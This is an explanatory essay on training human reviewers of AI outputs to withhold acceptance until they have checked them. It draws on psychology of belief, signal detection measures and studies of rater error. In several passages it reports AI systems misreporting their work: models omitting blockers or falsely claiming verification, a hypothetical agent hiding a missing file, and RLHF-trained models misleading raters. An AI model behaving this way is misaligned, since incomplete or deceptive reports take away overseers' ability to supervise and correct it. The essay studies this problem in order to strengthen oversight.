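# Training human reviewers of AI outputs to suspend judgment until they have checked

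## What suspending judgment means and how its effect on reviewing is measured

In human review of AI outputs, a person accepts, rejects, rates or corrects what an AI model produces. Companies use these reviews to train and evaluate models and to stop mistakes before anyone acts on them. Each use depends on reviewers noticing when an output is wrong. This is hard with language models, the AI systems that generate text and computer code, because their wrong outputs often read as well as their right ones. One possible remedy is to train reviewers to suspend judgment, which means not accepting an output until they have checked it against something else. Few experiments test this remedy directly. Interpreting them and the larger body of related work requires attention to what the reviewers were supposed to do and what the experimenters counted.

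### The reviewer's job

A rater is a reviewer whose judgments help to train or evaluate a model. For example, a rater might have to pick the better of two answers to a question about a country's pension age. Both answers are clear and polite, but one gives an age that was right until last year.

That choice is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the simplest version into four steps. First, raters rank several outputs. If more than one person ranked the same outputs, the developers then combine the rankings, for instance by majority. Next, they use the rankings to build a reward model, a program that can score any possible output. Finally, they adjust the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. So when a rater picks the outdated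 answer because it is better written, the mistake becomes part of the standard used to train the next model.

The job is different for an accountant reviewing a model's summary of a forty-page lease. The summary gives the notice period as 60 days instead of 90. Even with a good knowledge of leases, the accountant won't spot the mistake without checking the relevant clause in the lease, because 60 days is an ordinary notice period.

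A developer asks a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs programs on its own, to move customer records into a new database. One of the twelve source files is missing. The agent moves the other eleven and reports that the transfer ran and the tests passed. The report is true but omits the missing file, and the developer approves the work.

All three contain a subtle error that a reviewer can find only by checking, because the output reads fluently and seems plausible. The coding example is invented, but current models do behave this way. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that the two new models more often failed, in two tests, to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the same release, has a section on a test named Blocker Deception. On most other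 alignment tests, the new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to the highlights discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A newer model can evidently write less complete reports even when it matches its predecessor on most tests.

The omission matters because the report is often the main thing a busy reviewer reads. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one reason to test for such behaviour is that a model that misrepresents its work interferes with people's ability to supervise it. One of OpenAI's tests covers false reports during coding, including false claims to have verified something. Another gives the model a task that would normally need a search, disables the search tool, and counts how often the final message doesn't disclose that the tool failed. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed the search test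 ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra and misreported its coding work four times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports and ran both tests without its usual instructions to the model, so the figures don't show how often users meet the problem. They do show that the problem varies considerably between models, so a reviewer's experience with last year's model may be misleading.

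Researchers who study how people work with automated aids use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on an aid instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to a commission error, which is following an aid's advice when it is wrong, as the accountant does by copying "60 days" into a letter to the landlord. It can also lead to an omission error, which is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as the developer does. Omission errors are harder to avoid for anyone who reviews by reading, because there is no suspicious sentence to stop at.

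Overreliance is a broader term for accepting AI outputs that are wrong. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for product builders, also includes accepting incomplete outputs, so the term covers the developer's approval. According to the guide, the risk of overreliance grows as mistakes become harder to detect.

### What it is to suspend judgment

Suspending judgment on a claim means neither accepting nor rejecting it while keeping the question of its truth open. Philosophers dispute what sort of mental state this is, but reviewers can act on this working definition without resolving the dispute. A developer who suspends judgment on the claim "the transfer ran" treats it as unchecked and counts the records in the new database.

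Suspension of judgment properly ends with verification, which means checking an output against evidence that does not come from that output. Rereading the report more slowly is not verification, and neither is asking the agent whether it is sure, because its reply is also output.

Several other states look similar from outside, and a training course could easily produce one of them by accident.

Disbelief is a judgment, so a developer who reads the report and concludes that the transfer failed has settled the question as firmly as one who believes the report, and has about as little reason to check the database. General distrust is an attitude towards the agent, which a developer can hold without considering any particular claim ("these things always cut corners"). It may lead the developer to check, but it may also lead them to send everything back, including good work, which takes less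 effort than checking and looks like vigilance.

Low confidence also differs from suspending judgment, and is probably the easiest to confuse with it. One reviewer can think it 60% likely that a transfer is complete and approve it because that is more than 50%, while another can be 95% confident and still withhold approval until the count comes back. The second attitude is the one that matters with good models. If 19 reports in 20 are right, a reviewer should be fairly confident in the next one, so a habit of checking that depends on doubt will fade as the models improve.

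Just delaying a decision is the easiest way to imitate suspended judgment. The developer might leave the report open for ten minutes, answer some email, and then approve it without having investigated anything.

Suspending judgment is a state of mind, so an experimenter can't record it directly. The experimenter can log whether the reviewer opened a source document such as a lease, ran a search or queried the database before deciding, and can also add a "not yet checked" button beside "accept" and "reject". Time spent is weaker evidence, because a slow reader and a careful checker can take equally long.

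Suspending judgment also makes sense only when there is something to find out. Coyne points out that raters play different roles in RLHF. Some supply evidence about a fact, such as whether an output is true. Others represent their community's views or act somewhat like a small legislature, deciding how a system should behave. A rater can look up the pension age, but no document settles which of two condolence letters the rater prefers, so there is little point in telling them to withhold an opinion until they have checked. Even with factual questions, the wording of the task can discourage checking. One of Coyne's sample prompts, meant to draw on what raters know, begins "Given what you know", which comes close to inviting them to answer from memory.

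### From a check to a catch

Suppose a reviewer does learn to hold back. Catching an error still takes three things. The reviewer has to check the output, the check has to reveal the error, and the reviewer has to act on what the check revealed. If unchecked errors always pass, the chance of catching an error is a product:

chance of a catch = chance of checking × chance that a check reveals the error × chance of acting on it

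The second factor is the chance that the reviewer finds the error, given that they checked, and the third is the chance that they act on it, given that they found it.

If the three numbers are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, their product is 0.27, so the reviewer catches 27% of errors even though each number looks tolerable by itself. If training in suspended judgment raises the chance of checking from 0.5 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the catch rate rises to 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 49%, which would be a very good result for a training course.

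The same course does much less where checks are poor. If a check reveals only 0.2 of the errors, because the reviewer does not know where to look or because the evidence is scattered over forty pages, the catch rate starts at 9% and the rise in checking brings it to 16%. The proportional gain is identical (1.8 times as many catches), but the reviewer still misses five errors in six. It would be better to improve the checks than the habit of checking. Raising the share of errors that a check reveals from 0.2 to 0.6, with checking still at 0.5, takes the catch rate from 9% to 27%.

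So the value of suspending judgment depends on what the reviewer can do before judging. Microsoft makes roughly this distinction for software designers, between signalling to users when to verify and making verification easier. Designers and trainers can work on either factor, but an experiment that changes both at once cannot separate their effects.

The last factor is easy to overlook. A reviewer may find an error and still let it through, perhaps because they see 90 days in the lease and suppose that some amendment explains the difference, or because they are ten minutes from a deadline. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires both being able to tell correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference.

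The first factor in the product should be the share of outputs with subtle errors that a reviewer verifies, rather than the share of all outputs. Reviewers rarely choose at random what to check. They check what looks wrong, and subtle errors don't, so a reviewer who verifies half of all outputs may verify far fewer than half of those with subtle errors. This is perhaps the best argument for training reviewers to suspend judgment as a fixed rule rather than in response to doubt. A rule applied to every output, or to a random sample, can catch errors that arouse no suspicion.

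### What to count

The obvious way to test the training is to plant errors in a batch of outputs and count how many the reviewers catch before and after it. Some other measures are in use, but each has a gap that matters here.

Developers who run RLHF often validate their raters by measuring how well the raters agree with one another or how well they match "gold" labels that the developers wrote. Coyne discusses both methods. Agreement doesn't protect against subtle errors, because five raters who all read the outdated pension answer, like it and check nothing will agree perfectly. Gold labels do better if whoever wrote them caught the error.

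Researchers also measure reliance by having a person answer a question alone, showing them the AI's answer, and recording whether they switch. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme of this kind with four outcomes, including the good case where the person starts out wrong, the AI is right and the person switches. The paper acknowledges that the scheme cannot measure reliance when the person's first answer already matches the AI's. The scheme also does not fit most reviewing. The accountant, for example, never wrote a summary of the lease, so there is no first answer to compare with the AI's.

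Planted errors avoid both problems, but counting only the errors caught is not enough, because a reviewer who flags every output catches every error. Experimenters therefore need both the hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. A missed error is overreliance, and a false alarm is what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* calls under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice.

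Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, combines the two rates. It starts from the idea that each output leaves the reviewer with some strength of impression that it is wrong. Wrong outputs leave a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds some threshold. In the usual version both ranges follow a bell curve with the same spread. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of that spread:

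d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. A share of 0.5 gives 0, a share of 0.84 gives about 1, and a share of 0.1 gives about −1.28. A reviewer who flags wrong and correct outputs equally often has a d′ of 0, whether they flag 5% of all outputs or 95%.

Response bias, the position of the threshold, is the reviewer's general readiness to flag, regardless of how well they can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. It is commonly measured as c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)], where a positive value means reluctance to flag and a negative value means a tendency to flag. Papers differ in which response they model, and this changes what the sign means. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models accepting advice instead of flagging errors, so a negative c there means a tendency to accept.

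Suppose a reviewer checks 200 outputs, of which 20 are wrong and 180 are correct. Before training, the reviewer flags 10 of the wrong outputs and 18 of the correct ones. Of two possible training courses, one only makes reviewers more suspicious, while the other makes them better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

| | Before training | Suspicion added | Skill added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged (of 20) | 10 | 13 | 14 |
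| Correct outputs flagged (of 180) | 18 | 35 | 18 |
| Hit rate | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.81 |
| c | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Right decisions (of 200) | 172 | 158 | 176 |

The first column works out as z(0.50) − z(0.10) = 0 + 1.28 = 1.28. After the course in suspicion the sum is 0.39 + 0.86 = 1.25, which is the old d′ for practical purposes. The reviewer has simply lowered the threshold. After the course in skill it is 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.81. (The last c is lower than the first even though the false-alarm rate stayed put. That is because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint shifts when the curves move apart.)

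Suspicion led reviewers to catch three more errors but raise 17 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about six times as much harm as a needless objection, as may well be the case in medicine. But an employer could get the same effect with a memo telling reviewers to flag more, and false alarms increase as models get better, because there are more correct outputs to object to. *Beyond AI advice* found a related pattern in its model of advice-taking, where taking more of the AI's advice improves the result if the AI is more accurate than the person, and a neutral attitude is best only when the two are about equally accurate.

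Overall accuracy, the bottom row of the table, is a poor substitute for d′. A reviewer who approves every output makes 180 correct decisions out of 200, more than in any of the three columns. Accuracy can also stay the same while people change how much evidence they require. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applied signal detection to people using two designs of decision aid and found similar accuracy with both. However, the design built around a recommendation led users to require less evidence, and expertise in the subject did not prevent this.

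Reviewers who suspend judgment until they have checked should become better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, which would raise d′. For example, if the reviewer who catches 27% of errors checks half of the outputs, and a check wrongly condemns 2% of correct outputs, the false-alarm rate is 1% and d′ is about 1.71. If the reviewer checks 90% of outputs, the hit rate rises to 49%, the false-alarm rate rises only to 1.8%, and d′ rises to about 2.06. These values are better for comparison than as exact measurements, because the bell curves only roughly fit someone who checks some outputs and ignores the rest. If hits rise but d′ does not, that suggests the course taught distrust, and reviewers are objecting more without finding out more.

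The two courses in the table differ by only one caught error, 13 against 14, so the number of errors caught cannot show which kind of training took place. The test must also include correct outputs, and it needs plenty of both kinds. With 20 wrong outputs and 180 correct ones, the standard error of a single reviewer's d′ is about 0.3, so even the rise from 1.28 to 1.81 could be luck in one person, and a group of reviewers is needed to confirm it.

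## Why people accept what they read: theory and basic experiments

Training reviewers to suspend judgment assumes that they can understand an output without accepting it. Descartes thought people could do this at will. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea involves accepting it, and that people can only withdraw their acceptance afterwards. Psychologists have been testing which view is right since 1990, and the answer affects what training could change.

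### Interrupting people as they read

In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) turned the two positions into models of memory and explained them with the analogy of a library. A Cartesian librarian puts a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on every non-fiction book, so an untagged book is clearly unread. A Spinozan librarian tags only the novels. This saves a lot of work, but a new novel looks exactly like non-fiction until someone reads it.

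The two libraries give different answers only if something stops the librarians halfway, so Gilbert and colleagues interrupted people. They showed 35 students supposed translations from the Hopi language, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", and followed most of them with the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone sounded three quarters of a second later and the student had to press a button. In a test afterwards, students correctly identified 55% of true statements without the interruption and 58% with it. Interruption lowered the figure for false statements from 55% to 35%. It also raised the share of false statements that students mistook for true ones from 21% to 33%, although that rise narrowly missed statistical significance.

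A second experiment tested whether a warning helps. Students watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy, either before seeing his face (the warning) or after. Interruption again reduced accuracy only for false smiles, from 65% to 35%, and the warning made no detectable difference. Gilbert and colleagues took this as evidence that people can't choose to start from disbelief. The experiment was small for such a broad conclusion, with 18 students who each saw only one interrupted false smile after a warning.

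The third experiment is closer to reviewing. Students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then judged sentences about it. If they had speed-read a false sentence about ten seconds earlier, their accuracy on it fell from 83% to 76%. If they had judged the sentence the first time instead, their accuracy rose. So skimming a text first may make a later judgment of it slightly worse.

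Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone then tested for effects on decisions in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants played trial judges and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other look milder. Half of the participants also had to watch for a digit on the screen while they read the false statements. According to Read the Sequences, a collection of essays on reasoning, undistracted participants recommended an average of 7.03 years for the crime made to look worse and 6.03 for the one made to look milder, while distracted participants recommended nearly twice as long for the first as for the second, which averaged 5.83 years. Time pressure had a similar effect in another experiment, where people judged how much they liked a student.

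In most of these experiments, researchers told participants which statements were false. The students who read about glarks had to judge for themselves, but they had already learned the facts they needed. A reviewer facing a subtle error has neither kind of help. The results therefore mostly show how people fail to discard a claim they know is wrong, rather than how they fail to check it. They are most relevant to the last step in catching an error, which is acting on what a check has revealed.

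### Guessing, plausibility and coherent stories

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov replied in *Believe it or not* (2005) that the pattern depends on which sentences are used. Someone told that a twyrin is not a doctor learns almost nothing worth remembering. But people who hear that "Amy is liberal" is false remember that Amy is conservative, as the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* explains. They don't need a "false" tag, so distraction doesn't make them believe the sentence.

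What people already know also affects whether they accept a statement. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann found Gilbert's pattern for statements on which people had little knowledge, such as "toothpaste contains sulfur", but not for statements such as "soft soap is edible", which people reject quickly even when distracted. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, reran the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but less often when they were implausible.

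Because of these limits, readers are less likely to accept obvious mistakes than subtle ones. The accountant has no prior knowledge of this lease, and the 60-day notice period is plausible. Later studies still find a tendency to believe under these conditions.

The most damaging criticism is that people may be guessing. Someone who can't remember whether a statement was true still has to answer, and "true" is a sensible guess because most statements are true. Street and Kingstone (2016) tested this in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes* by adding an "unsure" button. Students watched short silent clips of people talking and learned after each clip whether the speaker had lied. Sometimes they had to respond to a tone while learning this. When the later test offered only "lie" and "truth", students leaned towards "truth" on the interrupted clips. When it also offered "unsure", they no longer did,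 although they chose "unsure" for only about 10% of answers. Street and Kingstone explain this with what they call an informed Cartesian account, in which people can be undecided and, if forced to choose, guess from what is usual in the setting.

Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They showed 208 people 60 claims about invented brands. Badges marked 48 of the claims as true or false, and the 12 unchecked claims had no badge. One group saw mostly true claims and the other mostly false ones. Both groups remembered true and false badges about equally well, which contradicts the Spinozan model. But when people had forgotten a claim's badge, their guesses depended on their group. The mostly-true group guessed "true" about 70% of the time, and the mostly-false group about 27%.

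One of their less prominent results may matter more for reviewers. The estimated chance of remembering a claim's status was about 0.6 for true and false claims, but only 0.26 and 0.36 in the two groups for unchecked claims. This may be partly because unchecked claims had no badge to remember. Still, a reviewer who reads a long output and plans to return to the open points probably shouldn't rely on memory to keep track of them.

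Philosophers who defend the Spinozan view put more weight on how people use a claim than on how they label it. Mandelbaum (2014) argues that people can believe a statement while knowing it is false, just as they can get angry at a rock while knowing it doesn't deserve anger. *Belief*, a later defence, adds that people use information they accepted while distracted as a premise in later inferences. Adding an "unsure" button to a memory test doesn't answer that point. The prison-sentence results are better evidence for it, so it matters whether they replicate.

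The crime-report findings replicate in part. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, ran the experiment twice, once with recorded voices and once in almost the original form. Both times, false statements swayed participants' prison sentences and other judgments, but distraction did not change the size of the effect. The distraction was not very convincing in the second version, where participants answered correctly on only 18% of the distracting trials, although it did worsen their memory in general. More importantly, undistracted participants were swayed by statements they had been told to ignore. The bias towards truth was considerably weaker when Pantazi and colleagues presented the statements as a list instead of a story. A language model's output usually resembles a story more than a list.

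Professional experience doesn't seem to help much. Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2020), in *Is justice blind or myopic?*, gave the same task to 42 professional judges with almost ten years' experience on average. The judges misremembered 25% of false statements as true and only 5% of true statements as false. They proposed 2.3 years in prison for the crime that false statements made look worse, and 1.18 years for the one that false statements made look milder. The size of that gap is uncertain because the analysis left out 13 outlying prison terms, all for the
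 second crime. The difference was smaller on a combined measure of prison term and severity, at 3.82 against 3.09 on a ten-point scale. More experienced judges did no better than the others.

The same paper reports a test of accountability on 71 students acting as jurors, some of whom expected to justify their decisions on video. False evidence swayed these students as much as it swayed the others. Those who knew about the video before hearing the evidence were worse at telling true statements from false ones than students who expected no video.

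### Trust by default, and an exception

Timothy Levine, who studies deception, bases his explanation on social behavior rather than the mechanics of memory. In his truth-default theory (2014), people assume that others are honest because others mostly are, and a few prolific liars tell a large share of the lies. People become suspicious only when something triggers it, such as a hidden motive, an inconsistency or a warning from a third party. On this view, believing by default is reasonable and fails mainly when a falsehood, such as a subtle error, doesn't trigger suspicion.

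People don't always accept what an AI model tells them. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, half of them deceptive. Each account came with a verdict of "truthful" or "deceptive" from a fictitious AI lie detector, along with the detector's confidence. For some participants the detector was right 54% of the time, and for others 89%. People followed the more accurate detector more closely. But the more confident the verdict, the more they departed from it, especially when the verdict was "deceptive". Their involvement either made the detector's performance worse or didn't improve it.

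Part of the confidence effect may come from the scale, since anyone who stays near the middle of a slider is further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. The scale wouldn't explain why accusations fared worse. Loconte and colleagues found that people overestimated their ability to spot lies. They also point to truth-default theory and the social consequences of calling someone a liar.

The theory fits better than it might seem to, because participants had both a person's story and a machine's verdict on it, and accepting an accusation meant disbelieving the person. Most reviewers, like those checking the lease summary, see nothing on the screen that contradicts the AI's output. Whether people accept an AI output therefore depends on what they would have to give up believing. The study also gives a reason to be wary of courses that teach general distrust, because people who overruled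 the 89%-accurate detector more often would mostly have been making mistakes.

### Suspension as an open question

Whether people can practise suspending judgment depends partly on what it is. In "Suspended Judgment" (2013), the philosopher Jane Friedman argues that it is an attitude in its own right, directed at a question. A reviewer suspends judgment on *whether* the notice period is 60 days, just as they might wonder or be curious about it. If suspension were only the absence of belief, there would be nothing to practise, and a person who had never heard of the lease would be suspending judgment on its notice period.

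Friedman also holds that suspending judgment is different from having a middling degree of confidence. Someone who hasn't seen the results of ten coin tosses can suspend judgment on whether each came up heads, and also on whether all ten did, even though the chance of that is about one in a thousand. In "Why Suspend Judging?" (2017), she ties suspension closely to inquiry, so that suspending judgment on a question means having it on one's agenda.

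Suspending judgment by asking a question is easier to practise than emptying the mind. A reviewer can turn "the notice period is 60 days" into "what is the notice period, and where does the lease give it?" A trainer can demonstrate this deliberate step, and a reviewer can repeat it. The reviewer doesn't have to act before automatic belief sets in, because even a Spinozan reader can raise the question a second after accepting the answer.

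Friedman also holds that a person shouldn't inquire into a question while believing an answer to it, so reviewers would have to give up a belief before checking it. Critics such as Arianna Falbo reply that double-checking is sensible. For example, a cook who believes the oven is off can still go and look. The critics' position is more convenient for training reviewers. If they are right, a course can teach people to check what they already believe, and it matters less whether Gilbert was right about how they came to believe it.

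### When a check is worth its cost

So far the discussion has treated unchecked acceptance as a failure of some kind. It can also be a sensible decision. A check is worthwhile when

(chance of error) × (chance the check reveals it) × (loss avoided) > cost of the check

Suppose that 2% of lease summaries contain a serious error, a check catches 60% of those errors, and each error caught saves $500. A check is then worth 0.02 × 0.6 × $500 = $6 on average. Checking makes sense if it takes $4 of the accountant's time, but if it takes $10, an accountant who accepts the summary unchecked is acting rationally.

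A more careful calculation gives a smaller margin. If the accountant acts on only 90% of the errors found, the value of the check falls to $5.40. If checks also wrongly flag 2% of correct summaries, at $50 each to sort out, the value falls by another 98 cents to $4.42, only 42 cents more than the check costs. If a better model then halves the error rate, even the original $6 falls to $3, which is less than the cost of the check, although each remaining error does as much harm as before.

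Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on whose losses are counted. The firm loses $500 when an error gets through. If the accountant expects only an awkward conversation, worth perhaps $50 to avoid, the check is worth 60 cents to the accountant and still costs $4 of effort. It is then rational for the accountant to skip the check, even though this wastes the firm's money. Raters who help train a model are an extreme case, since a wrong label may affect many later answers with no consequences for the rater.

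A serious gap in the formula is that reviewers seldom know the chance of error. They can't learn it by reading when the errors are subtle, and a reviewer who never checks won't find out that the 2% error rate has become 6%. Some checks are therefore worth making for what they reveal about the model, even when the single output wouldn't justify them.

### What each account predicts about training

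If Gilbert is right, training can't stop reviewers from accepting an output as they read it, but it could give them a habit of questioning the output afterwards. Because that takes effort, an employer would also have to protect their time and attention, and any gain from training should shrink when reviewers are interrupted or hurried. The results of Pantazi and colleagues suggest that removing distractions won't be enough. If false statements influence even undistracted people who know the statements are false, it may be better to teach reviewers to open the source document, such as a lease, before they read the AI's summary of it.

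According to the informed Cartesian account, reviewers can already leave a claim undecided, but a screen that offers only "accept" and "reject" makes them guess, and they guess "accept" because most outputs are right. On this account, training should teach them to mark claims as unchecked and return to them. Telling reviewers that many outputs are wrong would change their guesses, and so their response bias, but not their discrimination.

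Truth-default theory implies that teaching reviewers to spot warning signs will help them catch clumsy errors but do little for subtle ones, which have no warning signs. A fixed rule about what to check would prompt reviewers to check even when nothing in the output makes them suspicious. Friedman's account also supports such a rule, but implies that it should name a question to answer, since "be careful" gives a reviewer nothing to look up.

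If the economic account is right, urging people to check will have little lasting effect when a check costs more than it is worth. Training helps if it makes checks cheaper or more informative, for example by teaching an accountant to go straight to the termination clause, which cuts the cost of a check from $10 to $4. Otherwise the employer has to change the incentives. Accountability didn't help the mock jurors, but that is weak evidence against the economic account because they already knew which statements were false and had nothing to check. Experiments on incentives and forced delay in reviewing AI advice are a fairer test.

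One experiment could distinguish these predictions. Researchers would train half of the reviewers, pay half of each group for the errors they catch, and interrupt half of each of the four resulting groups while they work. If payment alone raised checking as much as the course did, the reviewers had lacked a reason to check. If training helped unpaid reviewers only when they weren't interrupted, that would suggest that checking depends on attention. If it helped them even when they were interrupted, that would be the best evidence that the course had taught a habit.

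## How often human raters of language models miss errors

How much a course could help raters depends on how many errors they miss now and why they miss them. Finding out requires a study in which someone knows which outputs are wrong, because measuring how well raters agree is not enough.

### Agreement and truth

In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked the errors in the same summaries. In one set they marked similar numbers of errors, 176 and 154, but mostly in different places. The overlap between their marks was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.34 with another scoring method. One or both may have been careless, or they may have had different ideas of what counts as an error, and the overlap alone can't show which.

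Agreement can also be fairly high when most raters are wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked online workers to mark errors in model outputs. The workers' agreement on whether an output contained a factual error was 0.64, which the researchers call good, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a second experiment, similar workers marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary outputs, while the researchers, who checked a sample carefully, found them in 20.3%.

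Some disagreement reflects taste or values rather than error, as with the condolence letters, and some comes from unclear criteria. Hosking and colleagues told workers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but workers still reported more factual errors in responses written for a different request. Some workers apparently used "factual error" to mean "bad answer".

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes one way to separate mistakes from open questions. Two people read a model's reasoning about a document and judged whether it was correct and whether any point was debatable. If both called it wrong and neither saw anything debatable, the researchers counted a clear model failure. If the two disagreed or saw a debatable point, the researchers called the case ambiguous only if neither person had made a mistake. An extra round of checking led them to revise 65 annotations in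 106 cases, which suggests that plain mistakes were common.

The answer key can also be wrong. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined cases in which a model's answer differed from the human label. The label was wrong in 13 of GPT-4o's 31 supposed errors and in 10 of o3-mini's 35. The researchers didn't recheck answers that matched the labels, where the model and the person could both have been wrong. Studies that plant errors or run programs against thorough tests have more reliable answer keys.

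### Early measurements, 2022–2024

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had contractors at OpenAI look for flaws in summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. The passages were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. The researchers asked some contractors to write summaries with a severe flaw that a reader would take a long time to find, and to describe that flaw. Other contractors then listed every problem they could find, with no time limit. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. With model-written critiques to help them, they found it 45% of the time.

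The study is better known for a milder figure. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe it as showing that raters missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. The 27% figure comes from summaries that people wrote to mislead, so it is probably too pessimistic for a model's ordinary mistakes. The contractors may also have skimmed, because they were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. They weren't simply too lenient, since the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 27% of the unaided contractors' objections invalid, although those writers weren't neutral judges.

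Hosking and colleagues then tested whether tone affects what raters notice, using hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or assertively. For assertive responses, the share that workers marked as containing a factual error fell to 2.2%, while the share the researchers marked rose to 24.6%. For cautious responses, the shares were 7.1% and 12.5%. Workers can't have caught more errors than they marked, so if the researchers were right, workers caught at most about 21% of the errors in ordinary responses, 9% in assertive ones and 57% in cautious ones.

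The researchers admit that their own annotations weren't strictly unbiased. In their first experiment, they combined four workers' marks mostly by majority, and the second used a similar setup, so an error that only one worker noticed would not be counted. Complex vocabulary didn't have the same effect as an assertive tone. The experiment couldn't isolate the effect of fluency because nearly all the outputs were fluent.

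*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the same raters' judgments of a model's outputs before and after RLHF. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. For the question-answering task, the researchers ran RLHF twice, with one reward model built from ratings of that task and another built from general chat preferences.

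| Task | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Random guessing would have been wrong half the time, so in one case the raters did worse than chance. The right-hand column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase can't be due to the model fixing its easy mistakes and keeping the hard ones.

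Raters did worse after RLHF despite putting in at least as much effort. On the questions, they used the full three minutes with both versions of the model. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine of the ten students made more errors. On the questions, raters also approved more wrong answers with complete confidence after RLHF, so a reviewer who checks only when in doubt would have checked fewer of the wrong answers.

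The time limit probably matters a great deal here. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or perhaps 3,700 words. That takes around 15 minutes to read, so raters could only search for the relevant parts. More time would presumably help, although the contractors in the summary study had all the time they wanted and still missed most of the planted flaws. The models were also small, even for 2024.

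### Later models and expert raters

Many models now give reasons for their answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these reasons help people spot wrong answers, using 19 university students and 40 answers to competition maths problems, half of them wrong. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight with the model's justification. They had three minutes for each, with a cut-off at four, and couldn't use scratch paper or a calculator. They judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the justification and 80.9% with it.

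The students made 127 correct judgments out of 152 without justifications and 123 out of 152 with them, a difference small enough to be chance. These results don't establish that justifications do harm, but they give no sign that justifications help. The students had passed a screening test in which they judged answers with justifications, so a less able group might do worse, or might benefit more from them.

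To measure justifications on a larger scale, Zhu and colleagues sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without the justification. They then calculate the rater's accuracy with the justification in each group and average the four results equally. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the model is.

They applied the measure with language models as the raters. They took one small model's wrong answers to school maths problems and selected those that the raters had misjudged from the answer alone. When the raters also saw the justification, they judged 71.7% of these correctly if the model had only learned from example answers, and 60.2% if it had also trained on preferences. More accurate models also tended to give justifications that were less useful for judging their answers. Both results fit what Wen and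 colleagues found with people, but they are much weaker evidence about people because the model raters' judgments agreed only moderately with the students' (about 0.5).

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested a more precise task, finding the exact step where a model's reasoning went wrong. People reading the reasoning as ordinary text found the step 66.1% of the time. Someone who misses the step may still sense that the answer is wrong, so this figure isn't a direct measure of the share of errors people catch.

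Raters with professional knowledge can miss errors too. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts, more than a fifth, contained errors. The task was familiar to the physicians, but according to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of them (65% to 75%) dealt with the errors inadequately.

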